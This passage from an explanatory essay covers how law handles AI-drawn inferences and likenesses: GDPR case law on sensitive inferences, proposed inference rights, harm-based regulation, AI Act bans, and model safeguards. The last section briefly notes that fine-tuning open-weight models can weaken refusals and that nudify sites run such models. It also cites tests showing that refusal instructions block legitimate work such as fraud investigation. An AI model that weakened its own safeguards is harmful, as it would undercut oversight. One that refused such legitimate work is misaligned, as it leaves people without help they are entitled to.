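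Letting people license their likeness creates another problem, because a young actor might sign away the use of their face for decades to get a first job. The NO FAKES Act would limit licenses for living adults to ten years, which reduces the danger, but a desperate actor could still be stuck with a bad deal for that long.

### When an inference counts as personal data

A rule about likenesses does not protect the forum user whose comment about hook turns revealed that they lived in Melbourne. In Europe, that user may be able to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers "any information" relating to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that this includes opinions and assessments. A company's conclusion that a customer is pregnant is therefore probably personal data, even if she never told the company.

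Some facts get extra protection, including those about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organizations may not process them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people in publicly funded posts to declare their private interests. An official body published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can often work out a person's sexual orientation from the name of their partner. The court held that data count as sensitive if they can reveal a protected fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

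Later judgments extended this extra protection. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. A wrong conclusion about someone's health therefore gets the same protection as a right one, so courts don't have to resolve the philosophers' puzzle about false guesses. In 2024 the court treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

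Taken literally, this reasoning has no obvious limit. A surname can suggest a religion, and a grocery order can suggest diabetes. If all data that supports such a guess is sensitive, an ordinary address book needs the same protection as a medical file. The court has not said how likely an inference must be before the extra protection applies.

The GDPR also exempts "purely personal or household" activity. It may therefore not apply to a man who privately asks a chatbot to work out where his former partner lives, although it does apply to the company that runs the chatbot.

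The GDPR also excludes anonymized data, so its reach depends on when data count as anonymous. EU guidance from 2014 tells organizations to consider whether anyone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer one attribute from others. Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer object in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques* that the third test would be absurd if applied strictly, because people publish data so that others can infer things from them.

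Acs and colleagues propose an alternative that resembles differential privacy. An organization would use its anonymized data to predict a sensitive fact about someone twice, once with that person's record and once without it. If the two predictions are similar, the inference comes from the group and passes the test. The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy's because the test covers only the prediction methods that someone thought to try. They concede that some inferences about groups can still do harm, and they want an ethics committee to review each data release.

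In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the GDPR that is still pending. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organization that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another organization could. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject this change. A leaked draft would also have limited the extra protection for sensitive facts to data that reveal them directly. That would have undone much of C-184/20, but the Commission left it out of the published proposal.

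Cheap deanonymization could make the new definition matter less than either side expects. If an AI agent can identify the person behind a pseudonymous account for $4, fewer companies can honestly claim they have no reasonable means of doing so. It would be hard, though, to prove what a company could have done if it says it never tried.

California's main privacy law covers inferences more explicitly, counting them as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, behavior or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people may ask to see such inferences even when the business drew them from public records that the law exempts. But the law's general right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so people may be able to see a company's inferences about them without being able to have them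 deleted. The law also applies only to businesses that exceed a certain size or trade heavily in personal data, so it doesn't cover an individual who makes inferences about a neighbor out of curiosity.

### Reasonable inferences and harmful uses

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people too little control over what organizations infer about them. People can usually correct a wrong address, but they have much less power to challenge a lender's conclusion that they are unreliable. The proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions.

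Before drawing such an inference, an organization would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could challenge the result afterward. A lender that judged applicants by how fast they scroll through a web page would probably fail the first test, even if scrolling speed predicted unpaid loans.

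The main objection to this right is that only accuracy can be measured. Target's pregnancy predictions might have easily passed the third test, on accuracy, but people disputed whether a store should make such guesses at all. A regulator couldn't settle that question by applying the right. Wachter and Mittelstadt can reply that the company would at least have to defend its practice before using it, whereas Target's customers didn't know there was anything to object to.

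Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that if ordinary data can reveal almost any sensitive fact, lists of sensitive categories cannot separate dangerous data from safe data. He would instead regulate data according to the harm and risk of their use. A grocery order would need little protection while the store uses it to deliver food, but a great deal if an insurer used it to look for diabetics. This approach suits cases where inference replaces theft, because it applies whether or not anyone broke in to get the data.

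But harm is much harder to establish than which category data belongs to. A company can look up whether its database contains diagnoses, but it may not know what a buyer will do with its grocery data. American courts have also taken a narrow view of harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the false reports only from the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses. A law based on harm would do little for people if courts ignored risks like the one the other 6,332 had faced. Solove's proposal partly answers this objection by counting risk as well as harm, but someone still has to estimate the risk.

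Lawmakers can avoid case-by-case estimates by banning particular uses outright. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the AI Act bans systems that sort people by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It also bans most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools. These rules are clear and apply before any harm occurs, but they are narrow. The first rule does not stop a company from guessing someone's politics from their forum posts, because those posts are not biometric data.

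### Safeguards in the model

Model developers can prevent some harms before a regulator steps in by training models to refuse certain requests, screening outputs with separate filters, and closing the accounts of people who break their rules. Grok's output on X changed within about two weeks in January, much faster than any of the official investigations has moved.

Refusal works better for some harms than for others. A system can recognize requests to undress the person in a photograph and refuse them all with little loss. But a stalker and a journalist checking a report from a war might use the same words to ask where a photograph was taken. Tests by Ko and colleagues showed that an instruction not to identify people can also prevent legitimate work such as investigating fraud.

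Many services that could use such safeguards don't. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics audited image tools on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and small applications built on them, and found that only 3 percent moderated their own output. Hugging Face's rules already forbade nonconsensual sexual images.

All these controls are less effective for open-weight models, because requests run on a user's own computer never reach the developer. The user can also train the model further, which can weaken its refusals, and nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

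A developer can still act before releasing a model. For example, leaving sexual images out of the training data makes nudes harder to produce until someone trains the model on such images. The same approach doesn't work against inferring private information, because inference needs only general knowledge.

It is therefore important, but not yet clear, how far the EU ban reaches open-weight developers. The ban applies to general systems only if users can get the forbidden material without "significant technical modification". What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer released the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned lawmakers that overregulation could endanger open-source development, while Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines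 until January 8, 2027.

Many people who want a fake nude go to a website instead of running a model themselves. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Regulators cannot remove Qwen from every computer that has a copy, but they can fine a site's operator and put pressure on companies such as Google and Cloudflare, whose services the sites still use. Someone who makes the picture on their own computer needs none of those companies, so only a law against making or sharing it applies to them.
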